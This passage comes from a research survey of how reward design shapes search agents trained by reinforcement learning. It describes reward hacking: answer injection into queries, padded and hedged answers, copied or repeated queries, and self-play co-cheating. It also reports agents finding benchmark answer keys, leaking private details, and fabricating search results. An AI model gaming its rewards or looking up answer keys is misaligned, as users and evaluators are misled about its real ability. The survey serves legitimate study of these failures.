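These judgements came from models and might be too generous, so the researchers checked them. A small model answered 62–67% of the questions correctly when given documents judged to contain the answer, 23–30% when given documents judged insufficient, and 1% when given no documents. On a second dataset, labelled by human annotators, the share rose from 23% for the weakest retriever to about 40% for the stronger ones.

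Kochergin and Konovalov studied evaluation, not training, and their figures partly reflect how rarely strong retrievers miss the gold documents. Results wrongly marked as failures fell from about 20% to 13% of all results. But a reward for gold passages trains the policy to avoid whatever scores zero. If the pattern carries over to training, then as an agent gets better at searching, a growing share of the searches it learns to avoid will be good ones.

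### Passages that merely contain the answer

Labelling by answer string began as a way to get training data without annotators. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017) describes an early system that retrieved five articles per question and kept only the paragraphs that contained both the known answer and the people and places named in the question. It ranked these paragraphs by how many of the question's words occurred near the answer. These filters would have removed the Budapest passage because it doesn't mention Slovakia. A passage about the Danube forming part of Slovakia's border with Hungary would pass, although it doesn't show which river flows through the capital.

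*Distantly-Supervised Evidence Retrieval Enables Question Answering without Evidence Annotation* (2021) states the underlying assumption that a passage containing the answer is evidence for it. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) reports a manual check of 20 questions from Natural Questions for which at least one of the top three passages contained the answer string. In 30% of the cases, the passages gave no evidence for the answer. With 20 questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%, and it may be higher for lower-ranked passages, which should be less likely to be relevant.

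Developers still use such labels to train search agents. *SIGHT* (2026) adds 0.2 to the reward if the reference answer appears in the evidence the agent extracted. On Natural Questions, *SEEDS* (2026) rewards the agent for opening documents that contain the answer. On HotpotQA, which has annotated evidence, opening a document that contains the answer but isn't part of that evidence neither raises nor lowers the reward. That seems a sensible compromise when nobody knows whether a document is relevant. Huang and colleagues compared an answer-match bonus with evidence coverage and found that stricter labels aren't necessarily better for training.

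### Outdated answers

A correct label can also become outdated. In 1990, the answer to "Which river flows through the capital of the country that Bratislava is in?" was the Vltava, because the country was Czechoslovakia and its capital was Prague. Since 1993 the answer has been the Danube. An agent trained on the old reference answer would get no reward for searching the current web and answering correctly, but full reward for repeating an old page or its own outdated memory.

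Many experiments avoid the problem of outdated references by using a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which is close in age to the questions. The problem is more likely to matter for agents trained on the live web. No one seems to have published measurements of how much outdated references harm search agents.

The nearest evidence comes from *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), which edited the passage that answers a question so that it gave a different answer, then counted the new answer as correct. Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 model got 24% of one set of questions right with the original passages and 15% with the edited ones. It may have relied on memory or found the old answer elsewhere. Either way, an agent that has learned an outdated fact may keep using it even when the search engine returns a newer page.

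### Eight copies of a false claim

For the main experiment in *EchoSpec*, Yang and colleagues took 1,114 questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. For each question, a language model picked a plausible wrong answer and wrote up to eight differently worded passages asserting it without support. The researchers added these passages, which they call echoes, to the 21 million passages of the 2018 Wikipedia. They kept the original article with the right answer, which they call the primary evidence, so the agent could still find it.

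The researchers tested five base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and seven published search agents trained by reinforcement learning. With eight echoes in the collection, the agents switched to the false answer on 58–73% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. A single echo was enough on 29–48% of such questions in the four models with detailed single-echo results. Those models had originally answered only 17–26% of all the questions correctly, so the percentages describe a fairly small subset. Larger models did no better, with the 32-billion-parameter model switching on 63% and the 7-billion one on 61%.

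One question asks when the person for whom William Flannery was an architect entered the publishing business. That person is William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887. Search-R1 searched once, without looking up Hearst, got three results repeating the year 1890, and answered "1890".

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents fail mainly at finding evidence, because the echoes fill the top search results and the agents stop searching. In the three models they analysed, the share of rollouts that retrieved the primary evidence fell from 53–72% with one echo to 20–31% with eight. With eight echoes, the agents gave the false answer in 25–34% of the rollouts that retrieved this evidence, about as often as with one echo, and in 70–85% of those that didn't. Echoes of the true answer also cut searching short. Search-R1's searches per question fell from 2.5 to about 1.9 whether the echoed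 claim was true or false, so it apparently stops once any passage states an answer.

Ordinary training would produce this habit. In a clean collection, the first passage that states an answer is usually right, and exact match rewards the agent as much for stopping there as for checking. Search-R1 was misled by the echoes slightly more often than the model it was trained from. But the same kind of training slightly reduced the problem in Llama-3.1-8B, from 70% to 67%.

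Failing to find the evidence can't be the whole explanation for Search-R1's false answers. When the researchers forced it to search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it reached the primary evidence in 29.5% of rollouts, up from 13.3%. It still gave the false answer on 55.5% of the questions it had got right before. Some of its extra searches were for the false answer itself, and these returned more passages that seemed to confirm it.

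### Training an agent to look past the copies

The proposed remedy is to train the agent on altered versions of the collection for which the right behaviour is known. The researchers copy the primary evidence, add echoes of a false answer, add the same echoes with the true answer substituted, edit the evidence to give a new answer, or delete the evidence, in which case the agent should abstain. True and false echoes have the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent can't tell them apart by style.

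The first stage uses demonstrations, because reinforcement learning can't reinforce searching past the echoes if the model almost never does it. A 32-billion-parameter model receives the titles of the articles that lead to the answer as a hint, and searches until it has confirmed the answer in the primary evidence. The researchers discard rollouts that jump to an article before anything in the search results has pointed to it. They then remove the hint from the remaining 3,582 rollouts and train the smaller model on them.

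The second stage is reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 if the agent has retrieved the primary evidence and 0.25 if it hasn't. Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence is gone and 0 otherwise, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda=0.1$. There is also a bonus for retrieving the primary evidence and the articles that lead to it. If $p$ is the probability that the answer is right and $g$ is what a right answer earns, then on an answerable question answering beats abstaining when

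$$pg-(1-p)\lambda>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{\lambda}{g+\lambda}$$

An agent that has found the evidence should therefore answer if its chance of being right is at least 9%, and one that hasn't should answer only if its chance is at least about 29%. The researchers subtract the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but they don't then divide by the standard deviation, because that would cancel $\lambda$ in a group of only abstentions and wrong answers.

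With eight echoes, the trained 7-billion-parameter model gave the false answer on 29% of previously correct questions, compared with 59% before training and 68% after exact-match training on the same questions. It reached the primary evidence in 26% of rollouts, up from 7%. Even so, only 17% of its answers were correct with eight echoes. On seven ordinary question sets, it answered fewer questions than Search-R1 but was right more often when it did answer (47% against 38%).

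The model gave in on 29% of questions after both training stages, compared with 47% after demonstrations alone and 69% after reinforcement learning alone. Removing the retrieval bonus barely changed the 29%, so the improvement didn't come from rewarding retrieval more heavily. Some of the resistance seems to depend on familiar wording. The model gave in on 19% of questions when the echoes came from the language model that had written its training echoes, and on 39% when they came from a different one.

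### Agents that write their own answer key

Reference answers are expensive, so some developers have a model write them. In a system called Dr. Zero, one model (the proposer) reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and another (the solver) is trained to match that answer. The solver attempts each question five times. The proposer's reward favours questions that are hard but possible. It is $(5-k)/4$ when $k$ attempts match, except that it is zero when all or none of them match.

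*False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposer and solver come to agree on the same mistakes. The paper calls this co-cheating, although it requires no intention. Suppose the proposer reads an article on Bratislava and wrongly records the Morava, a smaller river that joins the Danube there, as the river through the capital. Training teaches the solver to answer "Morava". When the proposer later writes another question from the same article and repeats the mistake, the solver sometimes gives the same wrong answer. If one attempt in five matches, the proposer gets the full reward, because a shared error produces the same match rate as a difficult question that the solver only occasionally answers correctly.

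To measure this, the researchers saved the source document, the proposer's answer and the solver's five attempts throughout training. Afterwards they had GPT-6 Astra work out an answer from the source document and grade the saved answers against it. About 14% of cases remained unresolved. The audit did not affect training, so neither model could adapt to it. Its main measure was false agreement, the share of attempts that matched the proposer's answer when both were wrong.

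Between the first and last of three rounds, false agreement rose from below 0.5% to 6.1% in a 4-billion-parameter model and to 8.8% in a 9-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, the solver matched the proposer 75% of the time but was right only 69% of the time, so the training signal overstated the solver's progress.

One remedy is to check each answer before training on it. Chen and colleagues had the same model answer every question six more times, three with the source document and three without, and kept only the questions where the two sets of answers agreed. That lowered false agreement only to 5.7% and 7.2%, presumably because a model that makes a mistake once will often make it again. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that older methods of checking programs against one another also depend on the programs being independent.

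Cross-fitting worked better. The researchers divided the source documents into two halves and trained an extra solver on each. Questions from one half went to the solver trained on the other half, and its answers determined the proposer's reward. A solver that had never trained on the Bratislava article would not be especially likely to answer "Morava". The main solver still trained on both halves. False agreement fell from 6.1% to 3.0% in the smaller model and from 8.8% to 3.7% in the larger one. Average accuracy on seven question sets, measured by cover exact match, rose from 40.0% to 48.8% in the smaller model and from 42.8% to 51.2% in the larger one.

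False agreement could also have fallen because the proposer moved to different questions, so the researchers gave the same 3,000 questions to different solvers. False agreement was 5.8% and 7.3% with the ordinary solver, and 0.4% and 0.1% with one that hadn't trained on the relevant documents. Splitting the questions at random, so that two questions from one document could end up in different halves, reduced false agreement much less, to 5.0% and 6.2%.

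This is good evidence that shared training data causes most of the problem, though it comes from two related models and one automated auditor. Cross-fitting needed 72–79% more computing time. It can't remove errors that both solvers learned before this training began, or errors repeated across many documents.

### When noise averages out

One counterargument is that imperfect labels have trained useful systems for years. *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) supports this for retrieval, where models trained on the sparse MS MARCO labels also score better under much fuller grading by assessors at NIST, the US standards institute.

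There is a simple argument for why this works. Let $r$ be 1 if a rollout deserves the reward and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad rollouts and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, at random. The expected reward is then

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r$$

The first term is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The errors only shrink the difference in reward between good and bad rollouts. With $\rho^+=0.3$ and $\rho^-=0.2$, that difference is half what it would be without errors, but good rollouts still score higher on average. If the two rates add up to 1, the difference disappears, and if they add up to more than 1, training rewards mistakes.

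Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders, mostly in mathematics and programming, and found that random errors mainly slow learning. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. One exception was a model that collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

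Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful. In an experiment covered by the review, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell from 86% to below 1%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Wrong labels copied from the model's own mistakes cause an intermediate amount of harm. They lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

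Missing gold labels probably do little harm if the omissions are scattered, but more harm if they follow a pattern. If annotators judged only the passages that one search engine returned, an agent can get more reward by writing queries that retrieve similar passages, whether or not they are the best evidence.

Whether any one passage contains a spurious match looks random, but an agent can collect more of these matches by retrieving more passages. If an irrelevant passage has a 2% chance of containing the answer string, retrieving three gives a 6% chance of at least one false match, and retrieving fifty gives a 64% chance. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained tool-using agents with faulty graders, so how quickly a search agent would learn to exploit this is an open question.

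## What do agents do to their queries when hits are rewarded?

The most direct way for an agent to get more hits is to change its queries. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to turn a question into a search query, without any example queries to imitate. The model reasons briefly and writes one query, and its reward depends on what the search engine returns and on correct formatting. Unlike a full search agent, it never answers the question. This makes it a good case for studying how a hit reward changes queries, because very little else affects the score.

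For questions with a known answer, the reward depends on whether a passage contains the answer string, and it is larger when the first such passage ranks higher.

| Rank of the first passage containing the answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5.0 |
| 6–20 | 4.0 |
| 21–50 | 2.0 |
| 51–100 | 1.0 |
| 101–1,000 | 0.5 |
| 1,001–3,000 | 0.1 |
| Lower, or no such passage | −3.5 |

The reward doubles when that passage moves from rank 21 to rank 20 but doesn't change when it moves from rank 5 to rank 1. For searches of the medical literature, the reward also rises in steps, from −3.5 for finding less than 5% of the relevant documents in the first 3,000 results to 5.0 for finding at least 70%. Neither reward penalizes irrelevant results.

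The largest gains came in literature search. The tasks were based on published systematic reviews, and the relevant documents were the studies each review cited. On PubMed, a database of medical papers, the original queries found 10.4% of these studies, the best earlier system found 24.7%, and the trained model found 65.1%. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of medical trials, the figures were 18.0%, 32.1% and 63.2%.

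These gains are probably mostly real. Someone writing a systematic review wants every relevant study and expects to discard many results, so recall is close to their actual goal. But the model may also have learned reviewers' habits. In a task about desmopressin, a drug given around surgery to reduce the need for blood transfusions, the trained model's query required the phrase "Randomized Controlled Trial", which the task didn't contain. Reviews of treatments tend to cite randomised trials, so requiring the phrase is a good way to find what a reviewer cited, but it could exclude relevant studies of other kinds.

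The improvements were smaller on Wikipedia questions. The share of questions with the answer string in the top five passages rose from 43.8% to 57.5% on Natural Questions, from 66.3% to 73.2% on TriviaQA's quiz questions, and from 57.4% to 59.4% on SQuAD.

### Writing the answer into the query

On questions like these, the model can guess the answer and write it into the query, which Jiang and colleagues call knowledge injection. These tests searched with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. A query containing "Danube" therefore brings up passages containing "Danube", so a correct guess almost guarantees the hit.

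To find out how much this contributed, the researchers had a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examine each query. It looked for an accepted answer that nobody could have derived from the question alone, listed the injected words, and wrote a cleaned query without them. The researchers then ran both versions and compared the retrieval scores. (The same cleaning can serve as a general audit step.)

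Removing the injected answers from the queries substantially reduced retrieval performance on TriviaQA, so most of the improvement there came from the model's memory. On Natural Questions, the cleaned queries still performed well, which suggests that the model had also learned to phrase its queries better. On SQuAD, cleaning made very little difference.

The paper gives two different sets of injection rates for the trained model and doesn't explain the disagreement.

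| Dataset | Injection rate in the main text | Injection rate in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | 33.4% |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | 56.9% |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | 10.5% |

The appendix rate is about 1.4 times the main rate for TriviaQA but more than twice the main rate for SQuAD, so a constant factor can't explain the difference. The datasets rank in the same order in both columns. It seems safe to conclude that the model injected answers most often on TriviaQA and rarely on SQuAD, but it doesn't seem safe to rely on the exact rates.

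Both sets also leave out wrong guesses, because the second model searched only for accepted answers. For example, a query about Slovakia that contained the wrong guess "Vltava" would not count as injection. These figures are therefore a lower bound on how often the trained model guesses, and the true rate may be much higher.

Jiang and colleagues describe the differences between datasets as adaptive behaviour, and the reward steps show why a model would learn it. Suppose a right guess puts the answer in the top five, for a reward of 5, and a wrong guess finds nothing, for −3.5. If the guess is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

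$$5p-3.5(1-p)=8.5p-3.5$$

If a plain query would have put the answer at rank 30 and earned a reward of 2, guessing is worthwhile when $p$ is above about 65%. If a plain query would have found nothing, guessing is worthwhile at any $p$ above zero, because a wrong guess scores no worse. The incentive to guess is therefore strongest on questions whose answers are hardest to find by searching.

### Is guessing the answer a form of gaming?

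There is a good case that putting a guessed answer in the query isn't specification gaming, because guessing an answer and then checking it is a sound and common way to search. On the Slovak question, an agent that suspects the Danube can search for "Danube Bratislava" and will probably find the gold passage, which states that the river flows through the city. A query made only of the question's own words might miss that passage, which needn't mention Slovakia or the word "capital". The user then gets a correct answer with evidence for it. The drop on TriviaQA after cleaning doesn't prove that the agent was gaming the reward, since the search may have found the evidence because of the injected word.

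Answer containment gives the same credit even when the query "Danube" returns only irrelevant passages, such as the one on Budapest. The search has then checked nothing, and the score mainly reflects the agent's prior knowledge. A reward for gold passages would weaken the incentive to guess, because a guess would earn nothing unless it retrieved the labelled evidence.

Now suppose the agent guesses the Vltava. The query "Vltava capital" will return passages about the Vltava flowing through the capital, Prague, and perhaps some older ones in which Prague is the capital of Czechoslovakia. An agent looking for confirmation could easily accept these, whereas a neutral query about the capital of Slovakia would have exposed the mistake. The reward would discourage the Vltava query during training, but a user's question has no reference answer. At best, the agent has learned to guess on the kinds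 of question where its guesses are usually right, and that may not help on subjects it knows less about.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that when much larger models searched a fixed collection of documents, more than half of each model's queries relied on information that had first appeared in its own reasoning, not in the search results. This figure covers every kind of hypothesis, including guesses about intermediate steps, so it isn't a rate of answer injection. The models were also general-purpose, so the habit may not come from training on hits.

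The researchers then removed all the documents that supported the right answers. On average, six models got 6.2% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory without searching. One of them, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own hypotheses and go wrong when they find no confirmation. That may well be right, but some of the drop could come from agents declining to answer when they find no support, which is good behaviour but scores zero here, whereas a guess from memory sometimes scores. Some of the remaining documents were also misleadingly similar to the evidence.

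Better evidence comes from the paper's new benchmark, which has 335 questions about obscure facts published within the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on these without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, an older set of hard browsing questions. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so the new questions probably aren't much harder to research. The models seem to have relied a lot on memory for the old ones.

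Whether injection counts as gaming depends on what the score is for. In a 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations, NIST argues that the evaluator's intent, not the model's, matters for a valid measurement. By that standard, a query containing a correct guess that leads to good evidence is fine for a user who wants a supported answer, but it is a problem for a developer who uses the hit rate to measure how well the model finds information it doesn't already have.

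### Repeated, copied and empty queries

Some of the queries that agents learn are more obviously strange. Jiang and colleagues also trained a version of their model that had to write its query without reasoning first. The reward did not penalize length, and by step 400 of training on PubMed, the model was getting rewards for long, wordy queries. By step 600, its queries repeated terms such as "ovarian atrophy" many times.

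This version still found 51.9% of the PubMed studies, more than twice as many as the best earlier system, so the recall score didn't show how odd the queries had become, but the running time did. Training and testing were more than eight times slower, and a test that took the other models about an hour took this one about ten and a half. The researchers stopped the run early because of this. They think reasoning led the other models to try more varied queries at the start, before settling into one pattern. That's plausible, but they compared only one base model with and without reasoning on this task.

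Repetition can also be useful. BM25 gives a word more weight when it occurs several times in the query. In a fact-checking task, searching for the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed" returned pages about unemployment. The trained model wrote a clumsy logical expression that named Ron Dennis four times and unemployment once, and the search engine ranked the right document, the article about him, first.

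Another agent soon learned to copy the original query instead of rewriting it. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this on datasets such as HotpotQA when they tried to reproduce earlier methods of training a model to rewrite queries, including the one in *DeepRetrieval*. They used BGE, a neural search system that compares the meanings of queries and passages, and rewarded the model with NDCG over the top ten results.

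Copying the original query was the safe choice because a typical rewrite made the score slightly worse. The original HotpotQA queries scored 0.663, while rewrites by an untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.637. Once every rollout in a GRPO group is a copy, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that query. The researchers' own run of the *DeepRetrieval* method reached 0.668, barely above the original queries.

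Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking. It's a mild case, since a copied query gives the user the same results as having no rewriter. Copying can even be the best policy for a particular question. When Jiang and colleagues tested a HotpotQA question about which of two people was older, the unchanged query scored 0.877 and a rewrite by GPT-4o scored 0. But better rewrites did exist across the whole dataset, where GPT-4.1 reached 0.712 with no special training.

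*SAGE* responded by subtracting a fixed penalty whenever the output was identical to the original query and changing the prompt to encourage new attempts. It also gave the model five rewriting strategies to choose from. Performance on HotpotQA rose to 0.689, and to 0.696 with extra credit for choosing the strategies that worked best. The strategies probably account for part of this gain. The penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by changing a single word.

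A rewriter can also produce queries that return nothing. In *QREF*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to rewrite the queries of existing search agents. For each search, their labels listed the names the agent needed to find. A query hits a name if about three in ten of its results mention that name. The rewriter gains 1.0 for a name that only its queries hit and 0.1 for a name that both its queries and the agent's hit. It loses 0.8 for a name that only the agent's queries hit and 0.2 for a name that both miss. The reward is the average of these scores over all the names.

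Under these rules alone, the penalty for an empty search would be only 0.2 whenever the agent's own queries had also failed. The researchers therefore set the reward to −1 if the rewriter produces no usable query, or if the average is negative and at least half of the queries return no results. No ordinary search can score below −0.8, so a broken query now scores lower than any query that merely fails.

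Chen and colleagues also instruct the rewriter not to add outside knowledge or hidden answers to a query. But the reward doesn't penalize breaking this rule, and it encourages doing so, because a query that contains the expected name will usually return results that mention it. Counting injected names before and after training would show whether the model still followed the instruction.

The hit reward improved final answers here. WebSailor, one of the two agents tested, got 10.8% of BrowseComp questions right on its own. Adding a filter for irrelevant results and a rewriter trained only on demonstrations raised this to 15.6%, and reinforcement learning on hits raised it to 17.6%. Reinforcement learning improved on demonstrations alone in seven of the eight combinations of agent and question set. Most of the gains were small, but they show that more hits can accompany better answers when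 a separate agent still has to use the results.

### Finding the answer key online

Chen and colleagues blocked websites known to host benchmarks, because an agent with access to the live web can find the published answers to its own test. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They ran three commercial agents from Perplexity on public question sets and recorded every source the agents retrieved. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the agents found copies of the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. In one case, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and gave that instead.

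When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. This lowered the overall score by only about half a point, but a difference that small can still change the ranking of leading models. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the dataset previews. Copies on other sites are harder to detect and block.

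NIST distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one, in which test questions appear in a model's training data. A test published after a model's release can't have been in that model's training data, but an agent can still look up the answers.

Medical exam questions are much more exposed, because they circulate on revision sites and forums. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six medical question sets. The agent retrieved both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older and widely copied set, but for only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. When it had found the answer, it was right more than 95% of the time on most of the sets and 73% of the time on MedXpertQA, where its accuracy over all questions was 41%.

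They estimate that this raised overall scores by up to 4%. The effect is smaller than the exposure because the agent would have answered many of these questions correctly anyway. On another question set, MedQA, they found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions.

Some developers now correct for this. Anthropic reports in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that an improved check found 11 unintended solutions in one BrowseComp evaluation. After it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

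These are all problems of evaluation, and none of the studies trained an agent to look for answer keys. But rewarding hits on the live web could teach an agent to do this if the training questions came from public datasets. A page that reproduces a question with its answer is close to an ideal hit, because it contains the answer string and is easy to find by searching for the question's exact words. An agent trained this way might become very good at finding answer keys, which wouldn't help people whose questions don't have one.

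### Private details in queries

A query also reveals something about the person or company behind it to the search provider, and a hit reward doesn't account for that. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) introduces 1,001 chains of questions, most of which move between a company's private documents and the public web. Each answer feeds into the next question, so the agent has a reason to put private details in its web queries.

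In one example, an agent searches the web twice for how much online traffic at a company called Lee's Market grew in 2020. An internal document gives the figure as 15%. The agent then needs a web page about something else that involves 15%, and includes that number in its next query. No single query reveals much, but someone who sees all three can work out that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

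To measure this, the researchers gave another language model only the web queries and asked it to recover private facts about the company. They counted a rollout as leaking if the model got at least one fact fully or partly right. This test is close to a worst case because the model sees every query in order.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with rewards for searching the right source, retrieving the document with the answer, and choosing that document to read. The share of chains it completed correctly rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the share that leaked rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. On a sample of 100 chains, a stronger evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, detected more leakage, which also rose, from 52.0% to 75.7%.

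The agent was also searching more, with an average of 7.4 web queries per chain compared with 3.8 before training. If each query had the same independent chance of leaking, a rate of 34.0% from 3.8 queries would imply about 10% per query, and 7.4 such queries would leak in about

$$1-(1-0.34)^{7.4/3.8}\approx 55\%$$

of chains. This is a crude estimate, since leaks often come from combinations of queries, but it's slightly above the 51.8% that the researchers measured. Training on hits probably didn't make individual queries more revealing. It produced more of them, and the reward gave the agent no reason to hold back.

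Asking the untrained agent to protect private information reduced leakage only to 25.5%, mainly because it made fewer web searches. Adding a privacy penalty to the training reward worked much better. Gurung and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability $P$ that a set of queries leaks. For a new batch of queries $w$, and the set $W$ of recent queries including that batch, the penalty is

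$$\max\big(0,\ P(w)-0.5,\ P(W)-\max(P(W\setminus w),\,0.5)\big)$$

The last term covers leaks that arise only when queries are combined. If the earlier queries had a leak probability of 0.3 and the new batch raises it to 0.9, the penalty is 0.4, even if the new batch would be harmless alone.

With this penalty, the agent completed 58.1% of chains and leaked in 6.5% of them. Opus 4.7 estimated leakage at 14.3% on its sample, still far below the untrained agent. The agent made 5.1 web searches per chain, more than before training, but named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%. It answered the web questions about as accurately as the agent trained without the penalty (66.3% against 66.8%), so it hadn't needed most of those private details to find the right pages. The tests used small models and documents from only three fictional companies, so the exact rates may not carry over to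 real deployments.

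## What do agents do to their answers when matching text is rewarded?

Most search agents are rewarded for their final answer, and they control its wording more directly than they control what a search engine returns. An agent can pad the answer, list several candidates, guess, say nothing, or copy retrieved text. The matching rule determines which of these raises the score, and changing the rule to stop one can easily encourage another.

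### Longer answers and lists

Cover exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, is the easiest rule to exploit because adding words can never lower the score. *R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter search agent, partly because the researchers found exact match too strict. During training, the model tended to write longer answers, which were more likely to contain the reference answer, and its scores became misleadingly high. The researchers then counted every answer of more than ten words as wrong.

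A ten-word answer can still contain several guesses. Asked which river flows through the capital of Slovakia, an agent could answer "Danube, Vltava, Vistula, Sava". This list contains the reference answer, so its cover exact match is 1, although the user still has to choose between four rivers. Its token F1 is only 0.4, but "It is the Danube river", which gives a single correct answer, also scores 0.4.

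Whether listing several answers earns more reward than giving one depends on how unsure the agent is. Suppose it gives the Danube a 45% chance of being right, the Morava 35%, the Vltava 10% and the Vistula 5%. The expected rewards are then as follows:

| Answer | Cover exact match | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Danube, Morava | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Danube, Morava, Vltava | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0 |
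| Danube, Morava, Vltava, Vistula | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0 |

Under cover exact match, a longer list is always better. Under token F1, a list of $n$ one-word candidates that includes the right one scores $2/(n+1)$, so naming a second candidate pays when

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1+p_2)>p_1,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p_2>\tfrac{1}{2}p_1$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the chances of the two likeliest answers. Token F1 therefore limits hedging but still rewards it when two candidates are close.

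Trained agents learn to list candidate answers. *MaskSearch* (2025) describes a model rewarded only for token recall, without the precision part of F1. The model added a lot of irrelevant text. A length penalty made its answers much shorter, but it began to list possible answers within the remaining space. The developers finally switched to a reward from a language model that judged the answers. The resulting agent scored 34.71 higher than the one trained on recall alone and 19.48 higher than the one trained with the length penalty. A model also did the final grading, which probably favoured the agent trained with a model's judgments, but the differences are large.

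*ZeroSearch* (2025) also reports very long answers in early experiments, and attributes them to an exact-match reward. This can't have been standard exact match, which would give 0 to a long answer that merely includes the reference. It was presumably a more lenient rule, closer to cover exact match. The developers switched to token F1, which lowers the score for every extra word.

Token F1 has more than one version. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines it over sets of words, so repeating a word doesn't lower the score. If the correct answer is "Danube", then "Danube Danube Danube" would score 1 under this definition, but 0.5 if every occurrence counted. The definition also doesn't remove articles, so "The Danube" would score only 0.67. A policy trained on hundreds of thousands of answers can learn to exploit these details, even though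 they would hardly matter to a person reading the answers.

### When a guess pays

Agents can't gain from padding or lists under exact match, because a single extra word reduces the score to 0. The highest-scoring answer is a bare string in the annotators' wording. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with each reward. Early in training, its answers were about 18% longer with token F1 than with exact match. Both sets of answers were very short, partly because the prompt asked for answers without detailed explanations. A bare "1890" is easy to grade but doesn't show the user how sure the agent is.

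Rewarding matching text also gives the agent no reason to say that it doesn't know. The reward that Yang and colleagues designed subtracts $\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so a guess that would earn 1 if right has a positive expected reward only when its chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A developer who wanted the agent to answer only when it was at least 50% sure would need $\lambda=1$, and for 90% would need $\lambda=9$. Exact match sets $\lambda$ to zero, so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right is worth making. Token F1 encourages guessing slightly more, because a wrong answer can share words with the right one. If the reference answer were "Danube River", the answer "Vltava River" would score 0.5.

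GRPO turns this incentive into steady pressure against abstaining. If four out of five rollouts guess wrong and one abstains, all five score 0 and get an advantage of 0. If one of the guesses is right, it gets an advantage of +2, while the abstention and the three wrong guesses each get −0.5. Under exact match, an abstention can never get a positive advantage.

In their experiments on echoed claims, Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for each question from the collection and told the model it could abstain. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abstained on 47% of these questions. After at most 100 steps of exact-match training with the Search-R1 recipe, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the run. On seven ordinary question sets, the published Search-R1 model also abstained 5 to 15 percentage points less often than the model it was trained from.

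The abstentions that exact-match training removed were mostly indiscriminate, though. All the models that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. The training still leaves users worse off when their question has no answer in the collection, because the agent now gives a wrong answer where it might have given none.

The search tool also contributes to the problem. A search engine normally returns its best-ranked passages even if none of them is relevant, so the agent gets no clear sign that the search failed. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Selvendran, 2026) removed the gold passages for 557 questions and had the search tool report this in one sentence. With no further training, two Qwen3 models went from abstaining on 23% of the unanswerable questions to 97% on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 28% to 57%.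 Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed because they answered from memory, although their abstention rate rose 16 points when the system prompt told them to abstain.

Search-R1 ignored the message and made up search results. Its exact-match training may be the reason, but Search-R1 also comes from an older model family than the Qwen3 models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. The Qwen3 results suggest that a model may readily abstain when a message reports that the search has failed, but rarely abstain without one.

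Penalizing wrong answers helps. When Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 in their own training method, the model abstained on 20.6% of the questions with deleted evidence, compared with 39.6% at $\lambda=0.1$. Its answers to ordinary questions were also right less often, at 42.3% compared with 48.4%. These figures come from single runs.

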